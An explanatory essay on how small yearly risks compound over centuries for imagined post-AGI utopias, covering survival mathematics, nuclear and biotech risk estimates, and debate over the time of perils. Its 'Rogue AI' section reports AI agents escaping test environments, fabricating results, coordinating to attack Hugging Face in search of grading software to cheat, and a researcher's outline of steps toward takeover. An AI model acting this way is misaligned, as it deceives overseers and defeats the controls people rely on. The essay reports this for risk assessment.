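# Cumulative risk over centuries in imagined post-AGI utopias

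## Yearly risk and how it adds up over centuries

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. Novelists, philosophers and AI researchers have described good worlds that might follow AGI in fiction, essays and policy plans. Some of these worlds are only a few decades old when the description ends, while others have lasted for centuries or thousands of years.

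A risk of disaster too small to notice in any single year can become a near certainty over enough years. A society with a 1% risk of disaster each year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. An author who claims that a good world would last is therefore also making a claim about its yearly risk, even without giving a number. To assess that claim, readers need to know how low the risk would have to be and what in the described world would keep it that low.

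### What counts as an end

An ending event is one that permanently destroys the good order depicted, whether by extinction, collapse or seizure of power. Human extinction requires the most destruction. *Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A coup that is never reversed could end the good order while leaving almost everyone alive.

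In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses a category between these two, existential risk, which he defines as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The Effective Altruism Forum post *what is existential security*, which collects the relevant passages, lists three forms this destruction could take: extinction, unrecoverable collapse, and unrecoverable dystopia. A particular utopia could also give way permanently to some other tolerable society, which would end that utopia without being an existential catastrophe. An estimate of extinction risk is therefore only a minimum for the risk that a depicted utopia ends, and perhaps a very low one.

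An event counts as an ending event only if the good order never comes back. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney treats a state of the world as persistent when, while it holds, the chance per unit of time of leaving it is low. His examples include constitutional rights and an independent judiciary as well as the survival of civilisation. He adds that for a difference to last, the opposite state must be persistent too. A dictatorship that falls after thirty years and gives way to the old institutions is therefore an interruption rather than an ending event.

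### From one year to many

The hazard rate is the chance of an ending event in a given year, provided none has happened before. Call it r. The world gets through a year with probability 1 − r. To last T years it has to get through the first year, then the second given that it got through the first, and so on, and these chances multiply:

survival over T years = (1 − r)^T

When r is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − r is very close to −r, which gives a convenient approximation:

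(1 − r)^T ≈ e^(−rT)

If the rate changes from year to year, the exponent is minus the sum of the yearly rates. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025) gives the textbook version, which divides time into ever shorter intervals. The product of the survival probabilities for these intervals then becomes e^(−H), where H, the cumulative hazard, is the area under the hazard-rate curve. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one event that ends the utopia over the whole period, which equals one minus the survival probability.

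| Yearly hazard rate | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% | about 2 in 10^44 |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| Rate that gives a 90% chance | about 0.1% (1 in 950) | about 0.01% (1 in 9,500) | about 0.001% (1 in 95,000) |

The same figures recur along the diagonals because the chance of survival depends only on the product of rate and time. To have the same chance of lasting ten times as long, a world needs a rate ten times lower. At a constant 0.1% a year, the expected lifetime is 1,000 years, but the chance of reaching 1,000 years is only 37%, because a few very long-lived cases pull the average up.

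The bottom row of the table gives a measure for particular depictions. The implied hazard rate is the highest hazard rate at which a depicted world would probably last as long as its author says. A 90% chance is a reasonable reading of "probably", though another reader might settle for even odds. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) gives a formula for converting between the two. The paper is about AI agents failing at long tasks, but the formula holds for any constant hazard. The time a thing survives with probability p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the time it survives with probability q. A world with even odds of lasting 1,000 years therefore has a 90% chance of lasting only about 150. Settling for even odds allows a yearly rate about six and a half times higher than the one in the table, which is a small change compared with the factors of ten between rows.

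A world usually faces several dangers at once, and their small yearly rates add up. Background risk, the hazard rate that remains after removing the dangers a depiction deals with, can therefore decide whether that world survives. If the total risk is 0.1% a year and an author describes an institution that eliminates nine-tenths of it, the chance of lasting 1,000 years rises from 37% to 90%. Over 10,000 years, the remaining 0.01% a year lowers the chance to 37%.

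In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Anders Sandberg distinguishes state risks from transition risks. State risks, such as those from asteroids or standing nuclear arsenals, last as long as the world stays in some condition. A transition risk occurs once, during a change such as the arrival of a new technology, and multiplies the probability of survival by a single factor. Most imagined futures after AGI begin after the transition. A 20% chance of failing at that transition would lower humanity's odds of reaching the good world, but it wouldn't affect how long that world then lasts, which depends on the state risk.

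### Risk that falls

If the yearly risk of permanent failure stays constant and above zero, the chance of surviving forever is zero. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) applies this result to anything that can permanently fail, from a civilisation to the data on a hard drive. He finds that the chance of surviving forever can be above zero only if the yearly chance of survival rises towards one fast enough.

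*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) states that the probability of long-run survival is above zero if and only if the area under the hazard curve is finite. The paper calls this area "cumulative risk", but it can be larger than one, so it is not a probability. In yearly terms, the risks of all future years must add up to a finite total.

Eubanks converts such a total into an equivalent number of years at the initial risk. He gives the chance of surviving year t as p^(b^(t−1)), where p is the chance of surviving the first year and b is a constant between 0 and 1, so the risk shrinks each year. The exponents 1, b, b² and so on add up to 1/(1 − b), which makes the chance of surviving forever p^(1/(1−b)). Eubanks calls 1/(1 − b) the "years at risk". If b = 0.6, the risk over an endless future equals that of two and a half years at the initial level.

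More realistic numbers give less comfortable results. Suppose a world's risk starts at 0.1% a year and falls by 1% each year forever, halving about every 69 years. Its total risk equals that of 100 years at the starting rate, which gives it a 90% chance of never meeting an ending event. If the risk instead falls by only 0.1% each year, the total equals that of 1,000 years at the starting rate, and the chance drops to 37%.

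Ord's example in *The Precipice* has the same form but uses centuries instead of years. He notes that at a steady 1% risk per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already existed. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90.46%. By Eubanks's method, this endless series of falling risks amounts to ten centuries at 1%.

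Ord calls the condition in which this becomes possible existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". He thinks zero risk is impossible to reach, so he asks people to treat risk as a budget for the entire future and to spend it with great care. The forum post adds that the yearly risk need not fall to meet this standard if it starts low enough and the period is finite. If the death of the last stars, for example, would end everything in a trillion years anyway, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year would total only about 1%.

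Falling risk is not always enough to give a world a lasting chance of survival. In *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), Ord considers an endless succession of hazards with probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving the first n of them is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero because the sum of those fractions grows without limit. That sum grows extremely slowly, however. If a world's risk was 0.1% in its first year, half of that in its second, a third of it in its third, and so on, its chance of survival would also shrink towards zero, but it would still be about 99% after 10,000 years. For a utopia set in the year 3000 or even 12,000, only the risk up to that date counts, so the infinite limit matters only if the utopia is supposed to last forever.

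Eubanks also examines backups as a way to lower risk over time. In one example, someone keeps data on a drive with a 50% chance of failing each year, adds one independent copy every year, and restores any copy that fails. The data then has about a 29% chance of surviving forever. This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If there is any constant yearly chance, however small, of an event that destroys all the copies together, the probability of surviving forever is zero. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single fault or event that defeats several safeguards at once. In a world with many safeguards, such events may make up most of the background risk.

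### When nobody knows the rate

No one knows a civilisation's hazard rate, and that uncertainty changes the forecast of its survival. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) considers a case where the rate is constant but unknown, and equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum. If the maximum is 1% a year, the average rate is 0.5%. A civilisation with that rate would have a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000 years, but averaging the chance of survival over all the possible rates gives about 10%. Nearly all of that 10% comes from the possibility that the rate is close to zero.

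Each year without disaster is also evidence against the higher rates, so an inhabitant of such a world in its thousandth year would sensibly estimate the hazard at around 0.1% a year, much lower than at the start. The estimate falls even though the world has become no safer. As Ord puts it, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed". An author who argues that a utopia must be robust because it has lasted so long may have in mind only this kind of decline, which requires no improvement in the world's defences.

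*The discount rate is not zero*, a forum essay, assumes a constant long-run risk of one in 10,000 a year and estimates that humanity will last another 8,200 years on average. In reply, Carl Shulman cites the climate economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that over long periods the lowest plausible rate dominates the average. Someone who gives even odds to a yearly risk of one in 10,000 and a yearly risk of practically zero should put the chance of lasting 10,000 years at 68%, and that chance never drops below 50% however long the period. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, another forum contribution, criticises a model in which the yearly risk never falls below one in 10,000. At that rate the chance of surviving a further million years is about 10^−43, which amounts to assuming that no advanced civilisation can last.

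These are good arguments against being certain that yearly risk has a minimum, but they don't help an author who needs the rate to actually be low. Ord notes that the benefit of uncertainty lasts only while rates arbitrarily close to zero remain possible. Once some minimum is certain, the chance of survival eventually declines exponentially again. The "time of perils" hypothesis, which depends on a near-zero rate being plausible, holds that existential risk is high now and will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

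### Humanity's track record

Extinction from natural causes is the one danger for which the past gives firm numbers. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be unlikely if the yearly risk were high. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) derives limits on that risk from how probable 200,000 years of survival would be at each rate. At one in 14,000 a year, survival would be about a million times less probable than at a negligible rate, so the paper rules out anything higher with near certainty. At one in 87,000, it would be ten times less probable, which gives a tighter limit with modest confidence. If the record of the whole genus *Homo* counts, about two million years, the second limit tightens to one in 870,000.

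Only survivors can do this calculation, which might bias it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore modelled several ways in which early humans could have become able to study their own past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the bias changes the limits by at most a factor of about two. If the extinction rate had been high, most lineages that survived long enough to develop science would have done so early, and would have a short record to study. The limits fail only if science almost had to take close to 200,000 years to appear, which the team considers implausible. The limits also agree with fossil evidence, where even the higher estimates for mammals are about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years.

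If the risk of natural extinction were one in 870,000 a year, a world would have a 98.9% chance of avoiding it for 10,000 years. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are therefore a minor risk for almost any depicted utopia.

The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over the period of the record. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years and engineered pathogens for less, so 200,000 years without extinction is almost no evidence about the risk they pose. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite John F. Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in 1962 would still have been more than four times their most cautious limit. The limits also cover only extinction. Humanity has outlived many empires and constitutions, so its survival puts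 no limit on how often a good political order ends.

### Reading a rate into a story

A novelist could fairly object that a story follows only one path, on which the world survived. Among imaginary societies with a 1% yearly hazard, about one in 23,000 lasts 1,000 years, and an author can choose to write about that one. A fictional world's survival is therefore compatible with any yearly hazard below 100%.

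Models of survivorship bias show why the objection is sound. In the extreme case that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered, observers can appear only after a fixed span of survival, so having survived that span gives them no information about the rate. An author who sets a narrator in the year 1,000 of a utopia creates this situation. Humanity's real record is evidence about the rate because nobody chose its outcome in advance.

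Short depictions, even if they were true reports, would also cover too few years to show that the yearly risk is low. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) uses a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophic failure for a century as a design example for space settlements. This requires a hazard of about 0.01% a year, which the paper adds that a successful ten-year prototype cannot establish. A settlement with a 1% yearly hazard has a 90% chance of surviving ten years, and one with a 0.01% hazard has a 99.9% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore hardly distinguish the two, although their chances of surviving a century are 37% and 99%. Two good decades after AGI would similarly do little to show which of these hazards a society faced.

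The objection no longer holds when the author claims more than the story itself. Calling a world stable or secure is a claim about how often worlds of that kind last, and so about all the paths they could take. Recommending a plan goes further, because the people who follow it can't choose the path on which it worked. If the plan leads to a world with a hazard of 0.1% a year and the author promises a thousand years, about 63 attempts in 100 would end before then. The hazard rate is then an assumption of the proposal, and a critic can ask the author to justify it.

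Authors deal with the assumption in three ways. In the first, *risk left unstated*, the author shows a lasting good world without discussing how it might end. Readers can't infer the author's beliefs from this omission, and it is not a fault in fiction.

In a utopia with *risk ruled out by stipulation*, the author assumes that the world is safe. A philosopher might suppose that war and disaster are over to ask what people would then do with their lives. The assumption is legitimate for that purpose, but it gives no reason to expect such a world, and anyone who recommends that world needs a separate argument that it would be safe.

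The remaining label, *low risk argued for*, applies when the author names something that would hold the hazard rate down, such as a treaty, an inspection system or an AI guardian, and gives reasons to think it would work. Only these cases allow a full comparison between the implied hazard rate and the mechanism: which ending events the mechanism covers, how often it would fail, whether one fault could defeat all its parts, and whether the remaining risk would keep falling. The same work can get different labels for different dangers, for instance if its author argues at length about war but doesn't mention a seizure of power.

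## How large the yearly risk from accidents, rogue AI and war might be

To have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, a world needs a hazard rate of about 0.01% a year. Natural disasters account for little of that risk, which leaves most of it for dangers that people create. The main ones include war, accidents with dangerous technology, and rogue AI (AI systems that act against their operators' intentions and outside their control). None of these has yet caused a worldwide ending event, so researchers measure smaller or more frequent events, such as lesser wars or false alarms, and then have to judge how often these would lead to an ending event.

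### War

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report the largest survey of expert opinion on nuclear risk in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Spread over the roughly twenty and a half years that remained, that is about 0.25% and 0.05% a year.

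Williams and colleagues also list four earlier surveys and convert their medians to yearly rates. The last column below shows the chance of going 1,000 years without the event if the yearly rate never changed.

| Forecasters | Event | Median forecast | Yearly rate | Chance of none in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% | 0.1% |
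| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% | practically zero |
| 50 security experts, 2015 | Nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War by 2030 | 6.8% | 0.45% | 1% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | Loss of at least 10% of humanity to nuclear weapons by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% | 33% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 4% | 0.05% | about 60% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% | 8% |
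| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% | about 60% |

The 2015 figure is uncertain because Williams and colleagues give the median as 5% over 25 years in one place and 6.8% by 2030 in another. The results from 2022 and 2024 are also hard to reconcile. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, eighty times the threshold in the 2024 survey, so the 2022 event should be much less likely. Yet the superforecasters' yearly rate is about 0.05% for both. The two groups may have disagreed, or they may not have adjusted enough for the size of the event. Superforecasters earned their reputation on events far more common than nuclear war, and nobody can check whether their skill carries over to forecasting it.

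The 2022 forecasters also gave probabilities for 2030 and 2050. The experts' answers imply a yearly risk of 0.11% or 0.12% whichever date is used, so they apparently didn't expect the risk to fall much this century.

A war that killed 10 million people would kill only about one person in 800 worldwide. The Second World War killed more than that in battle alone, and most of the countries that fought in it recovered. Suppose that one nuclear catastrophe in ten permanently destroyed the good order. The experts' rate would then imply a hazard of 0.025% a year, and a 78% chance of lasting 1,000 years. The superforecasters' rate would imply 0.005% a year, and a 95% chance. The one-in-ten figure is a guess that would be too high for human extinction and perhaps too low for a utopia that depends on delicate political institutions.

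The policies in the survey would help, but not enough for a thousand-year utopia. Williams and colleagues asked about six, including a secure communications network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states and national reviews of the safeguards against accidental use. The median expert thought all six together would halve the risk. Halving a rate of 0.25% a year raises the chance of 1,000 years without a nuclear catastrophe from 8% to 29%. The experts also spread the risk fairly evenly over five rivalries, including those between Russia and NATO and between India and Pakistan, so permanently settling any one of them would leave most of the risk.

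A single yearly rate doesn't show how much the danger varies from year to year. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collects forecasts from autumn 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave that a 16% chance within a year. Six weeks later another group, Good Judgment, gave it 5%. Samotsvety put the chance of a nuclear war spreading beyond Ukraine at 1.6%. If an imagined world had a 0.05% risk of such a war in most years, but 2% in one crisis year out of every twenty, its average risk would be about 0.15% a year. The crisis years would contribute two-thirds of that, so a story set in a few calm decades would leave out most of the danger.

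### Whether the long peace is luck

Historical data offer a check on these opinions. Large wars between states have been fairly rare since 1945, a pattern that historians call the long peace. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether chance alone could explain this pattern. He describes the method again in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019).

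Clauset starts from a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who studied the statistics of war in the mid-20th century. In this model, new wars begin at a constant average rate, and the probability that a war kills x people is proportional to x^(−α). Clauset estimates α at 1.53 from the larger wars in a standard dataset of 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. With α that low, the average number of deaths per war does not converge as more wars occur, because one enormous war can kill more people than all the others combined. The median war in the data killed about 8,000 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Long periods without a very large war are normal under such a distribution.

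To test whether the long peace could be due to chance, Clauset kept the actual starting years of the 95 wars and replaced the size of each with a random draw from the real sizes. He then counted the large wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. The real world had five between 1940 and 2003. In 62% of the simulated histories, some 64-year period had five or fewer, so a long peace would often occur even if the underlying risk of large wars had not changed. If the pattern continued, with one large war about every 13 years, it would take roughly another century to become statistically distinguishable from chance. Even if no large war had begun after 2003, it would take only a few decades less.

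If nothing has changed, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century, or about 0.6% a year. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one for 1,000 years is about 0.4%.

Other statisticians do find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled wars of all sizes instead of concentrating on the largest, and found that battle deaths most likely shifted for the better in 1950. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) also places a change around 1950, along with others around the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no decline in the raw sizes of wars, but reports some evidence of a decline from 1947 in another part of the analysis. Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers treat population growth. Clauset counts absolute deaths, and he argues that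 dividing by world population nearly always makes violence appear to decline.

These results conflict less than they seem to. With so few large wars to study, Clauset can rule out a dramatic improvement after 1945 but not a modest one. A modest improvement isn't enough for a world that has to last 1,000 years. The other studies also give little reason to expect a permanent improvement, since the rate that improved around 1950, after the two world wars, had apparently worsened around 1910, before them.

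The size of a war is hard to predict even after the war has begun. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, compared battle deaths from one year to the next in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. Deaths rose tenfold or even a hundredfold about as often as they fell by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to subside, while wars between states remained at risk of escalating further, though the sample included only 18 wars between states that lasted more than a year. If wars do grow in this way, a society that has reduced the number of wars could still face a rare one that keeps growing.

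### False alarms and laboratory accidents

A nuclear war could also start by mistake. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) counts 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984. It also describes two serious cases at NORAD, the North American air defence command. In 1960 its warning system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty after a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon. In 1979 an operator mistakenly connected a tape of simulated attack data.

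The best-known false alarm occurred in 1983, when a Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of five American missiles (*A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019). The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, didn't follow protocol. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) notes that a computer would have followed it, and that some analysts think a war might then have started. The essay treats accident as the most likely route to nuclear war, but adds that nobody knows the probability and that estimates vary widely.

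The yearly risk of accidental war equals the number of false alarms per year, about 144, multiplied by the chance that an alarm leads to war. Nobody has measured that chance, and the estimate depends almost entirely on it. If one alarm in 100,000 led to war, the risk would be 0.14% a year, and the chance of avoiding such a war for 1,000 years would be 24%. If one in 10 million did, the chance of avoiding it for 1,000 years would be 99%.

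The record of alarms can't supply the yearly risk of war either. None of the 1,152 alarms led to war, so the chance of war per alarm is unlikely to be above about one in 385. But at 144 alarms a year, a chance that high would still mean a war every 2.7 years on average. Eight years without a war would give the same limit even if nobody had counted the alarms. The calculation also treats every alarm alike, although operators dismiss most of them quickly and only a few resemble Petrov's. After a bad scare, people may repair the fault, and then the old count no longer describes the system.

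The experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed gave some precursors little weight. Their median forecast of catastrophe didn't change when they imagined that a nuclear weapon had gone off by accident. They may be right, since a single explosion need not start a war, but this shows how much estimating the risk of catastrophe from near misses depends on judgement.

Laboratories present the same difficulty, with even less data. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) cites a worldwide pandemic in the late 1970s that came from an organism preserved in a laboratory, and whose descendants circulated for 30 years. This is good evidence that a laboratory can cause a pandemic, but the pandemic came nowhere near ending civilisation and is very little help in estimating how often a laboratory would cause one that did.

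### Rogue AI

The evidence on rogue AI is the newest, and it comes from systems that change within months. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave outside assessors access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it highly robust against the companies' defences, though it expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their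 users' intentions, for instance by leaving a test environment or fabricating results.

A more serious incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Ajeya Cotra, writes in *the hugging face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. Most of the 700 were looking for information about the software that scored their test, which would have helped them cheat. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has also reported agents escaping test environments to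 cheat on tasks.

Cotra thinks this was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a takeover. The steps she describes as still missing are large. Agents would have to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company, bring later and more capable models into the group, weaken the company's monitoring, and gain control of its AI development as staff delegated more work. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on those systems, so the agents could seize power. She expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. One reader replied that most routes to a takeover would not be available that soon. Another suggested, as a simpler explanation than rogue agency, that a system trying very hard to complete its task may find it useful to hide information or influence the evaluator.

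Cotra's "more than 50%" is an estimate of how far AI behaviour has come towards a takeover, so even if it is right, it can't be used as the probability of one. The 44 incidents don't give a rate either, because the count depends on how many agents the companies ran and how closely anyone watched them. METR is still urging companies to log such incidents systematically. Any of the four companies could also have silently left the assessment before approving the use of its information. Much of the danger may come from models that don't exist yet, which the count can't include.

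The incidents of 2026 may mainly reflect the risk of the transition to AGI, which counts only once in the odds of reaching a utopia set centuries later. They matter to the utopia's yearly risk if it keeps building new kinds of AI. Suppose a new generation arrives every two years, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of taking over. That is a hazard rate of 0.05% a year, which alone would cut the chance of lasting 1,000 years to 61%.

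### When more actors could end civilisation

Nuclear forecasts concern a handful of governments. Sotos asks what would happen if biotechnology gave comparable power to thousands or millions of people. His model has two quantities. E is the number of actors, whether individuals, groups or states, who control a means of ending civilisation. P is the yearly chance that any one of them will use it, deliberately or by mistake. If the actors behave independently and the first use always succeeds, the chance of surviving y years is

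(1 − P)^(Ey)

This is the survival formula again, with a hazard rate of about E × P. Half of such civilisations would have ended by the median lifetime, which is about 0.7/(E × P) because the natural logarithm of 2 is roughly 0.7.

Sotos counts about two actors today who could end civilization, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilization to have a median lifetime of 1,000 years, each could have at most a 0.035% chance per year of ending it. To estimate how many people might be able to exploit a future genetic weapon, he searched PubMed, an index of medical research. He found more than 1.5 million author names on papers about genetic techniques published over eight years, and about 180,000 of those names appeared on at least five papers. If a million actors each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending civilization, its median lifetime would be about 700 years.

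The number of actors may also grow. If it rises at a continuous rate r, the exposure over y years is no longer E × y but E × (e^(ry) − 1)/r, where E is the starting number. Setting the two exposures equal converts M, the median lifetime with a constant number of actors, into the median with a growing number:

ln(1 + rM)/r

For M = 600 years and growth of 1% a year, this gives ln(7)/0.01, or about 195 years, which Sotos reports as about 190. By then there are seven times as many capable actors, and the hazard rate has risen from about 0.12% to 0.8% a year.

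Making each actor safer helps surprisingly little while the number of actors keeps growing. If P fell to a tenth of its value, the median lifetime would rise from 600 to 6,000 years if the number of actors stayed constant, but only from about 195 to 411 years if it grew by 1% a year. With that growth, a further tenfold cut in P would add only about 230 years.

Sotos has no measurement of P, and writing a genetics paper is far from having a weapon. He assumes that the first use always ends civilisation, which ignores attacks that partly fail and frighten people into taking better precautions. He acknowledges that endless growth makes no sense over long periods. In his terms, good defences reduce E, so risk could fall if they developed faster than new weapons, but he doubts that defence can keep up with biology. Some of his other assumptions are too optimistic. If actors differ in how dangerous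 they are, the chance of survival is lower than their average suggests, and a single capable person determined to end civilisation would end it at once.

The model is most useful for showing the importance of growth in E, the number of actors with the means to end civilisation. Sotos notes that E could include machine intelligences, so it might grow much faster than 1% a year in a future with cheap and powerful AI. An author who gives everyone such AI needs to explain what stops the number of dangerous actors from rising. Sotos leaves open whether anything short of perfect surveillance could bring P to zero.

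### Several small risks together

Suppose a future world has a hazard rate of 0.05% a year from war, 0.03% from accidents and 0.02% from rogue AI. These figures are invented, and all are small compared with those in the surveys above. Together they come to 0.1% a year, which gives the world a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the inhabitants abolished war, the chance would rise only to about 61%. Eliminating accidents too would raise it to 82%, and they would still have to halve the risk from rogue AI to reach 90%. Reducing all three risks by nine-tenths would also bring the chance to 90%.

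A utopia with thorough protection against one risk may therefore be less likely to survive than one with decent protection against all of them. A safeguard can also add a risk. If a treaty prevents war, for example, the total risk should include the chance that the treaty breaks down.

Real estimates are harder to add than invented ones. The experts' forecasts of nuclear catastrophe already include wars that start by accident, so adding a separate figure for false alarms would count those wars twice. Adding the estimates can also understate the danger, because a war might disable the systems that contain pathogens or monitor AI, a common-cause failure that would raise several risks at once.

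### What a clean record can show

The world has had nuclear weapons for 81 years without an ending event. If the hazard rate had been a constant r, the chance of this would be about e^(−81r), which drops to 5% when r is about 3.7% a year. By the usual statistical standard, the record excludes only rates above that. The chance of getting through all 81 years would have been 44% at a rate of 1% a year, 92% at 0.1% and 99.9% at 0.001%, so the record gives little reason to prefer 0.001% to 0.1%.

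As a rule of thumb, a period without an event rules out constant yearly rates above about three divided by the number of years. Showing that a rate is below 0.01% a year would take about 30,000 years without an event, and showing that it is below 0.001% would take about 300,000. Capable AI agents have existed for only a few years, and three years without a takeover would barely rule out a rate of one takeover a year. These calculations assume that conditions stay the same, but conditions would change over 30,000 years and, for AI, even over three.

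Anyone who claims a very low yearly risk for a future society must calculate it from how the safeguards work, and such calculations can be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Its designers understood the physics well, but their model left out reactions of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, and the explosion was far more powerful than planned. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

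The possibility of such a mistake can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose engineers calculate a hazard rate of 0.0001% a year, but there is a 1% chance that they have overlooked something and the true rate is 0.1%. The chance of an ending event next year is then about 0.0011%, eleven times what they calculated, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possible mistake. Safeguards that lower the calculated rate would barely change that figure unless the engineers also became more certain that their analysis was right.

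## The dispute over whether risk can fall and stay low

Humanity could survive for a very long time despite a high risk today if the risk later falls far enough and stays low. The time of perils hypothesis claims that it will. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued in several papers that supporters of the hypothesis give little reason to believe it. He mainly disputes the view that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than causes such as fighting poverty. Many people who hold this view also think that existential risk is very high, and Thorstad shows that the two beliefs are hard to reconcile unless the risk soon drops steeply. Authors who imagine a dangerous present followed by a safe millennium must assume the same drop.

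### Thorstad's model

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad starts from a simple model, which he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in an earlier working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). He assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that every century carries the same existential risk, r. He also treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, so nothing of value follows one. Humanity survives the first i centuries with probability (1 − r)^i, which makes the expected value of the future

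v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and changes nothing later. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. If humanity survives, it gets this century, worth v, and the future after it, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r, so the programme is worth

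(f × r) × (v/r) = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher starting risk makes the programme more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but it proportionally shortens the future that the programme protects, so the two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life.

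Thorstad then relaxes his assumptions. If the value of a century rises steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century when the risk is 20% and 50 centuries when it is 0.2%. A programme that cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century when the risk starts at 20%, and one that cuts it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. None of these changes makes reducing risk astronomically valuable while the risk stays high.

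### How low later risk must be

The time of perils hypothesis does change the result. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops permanently to a lower level, s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term covers the perilous centuries and never exceeds fv. The second is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the remaining perilous ones, times the value of the safe future. This product can be very large, but only if N is small and s is very low.

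The table uses Thorstad's example, a 10% cut in a risk of 20% per century. The middle columns give the value of the cut in centuries of human life, and the last column gives the chance that a world already past the danger would last 1,000 years.

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | Chance of 1,000 years once safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 90% |
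| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 | 99.9% |

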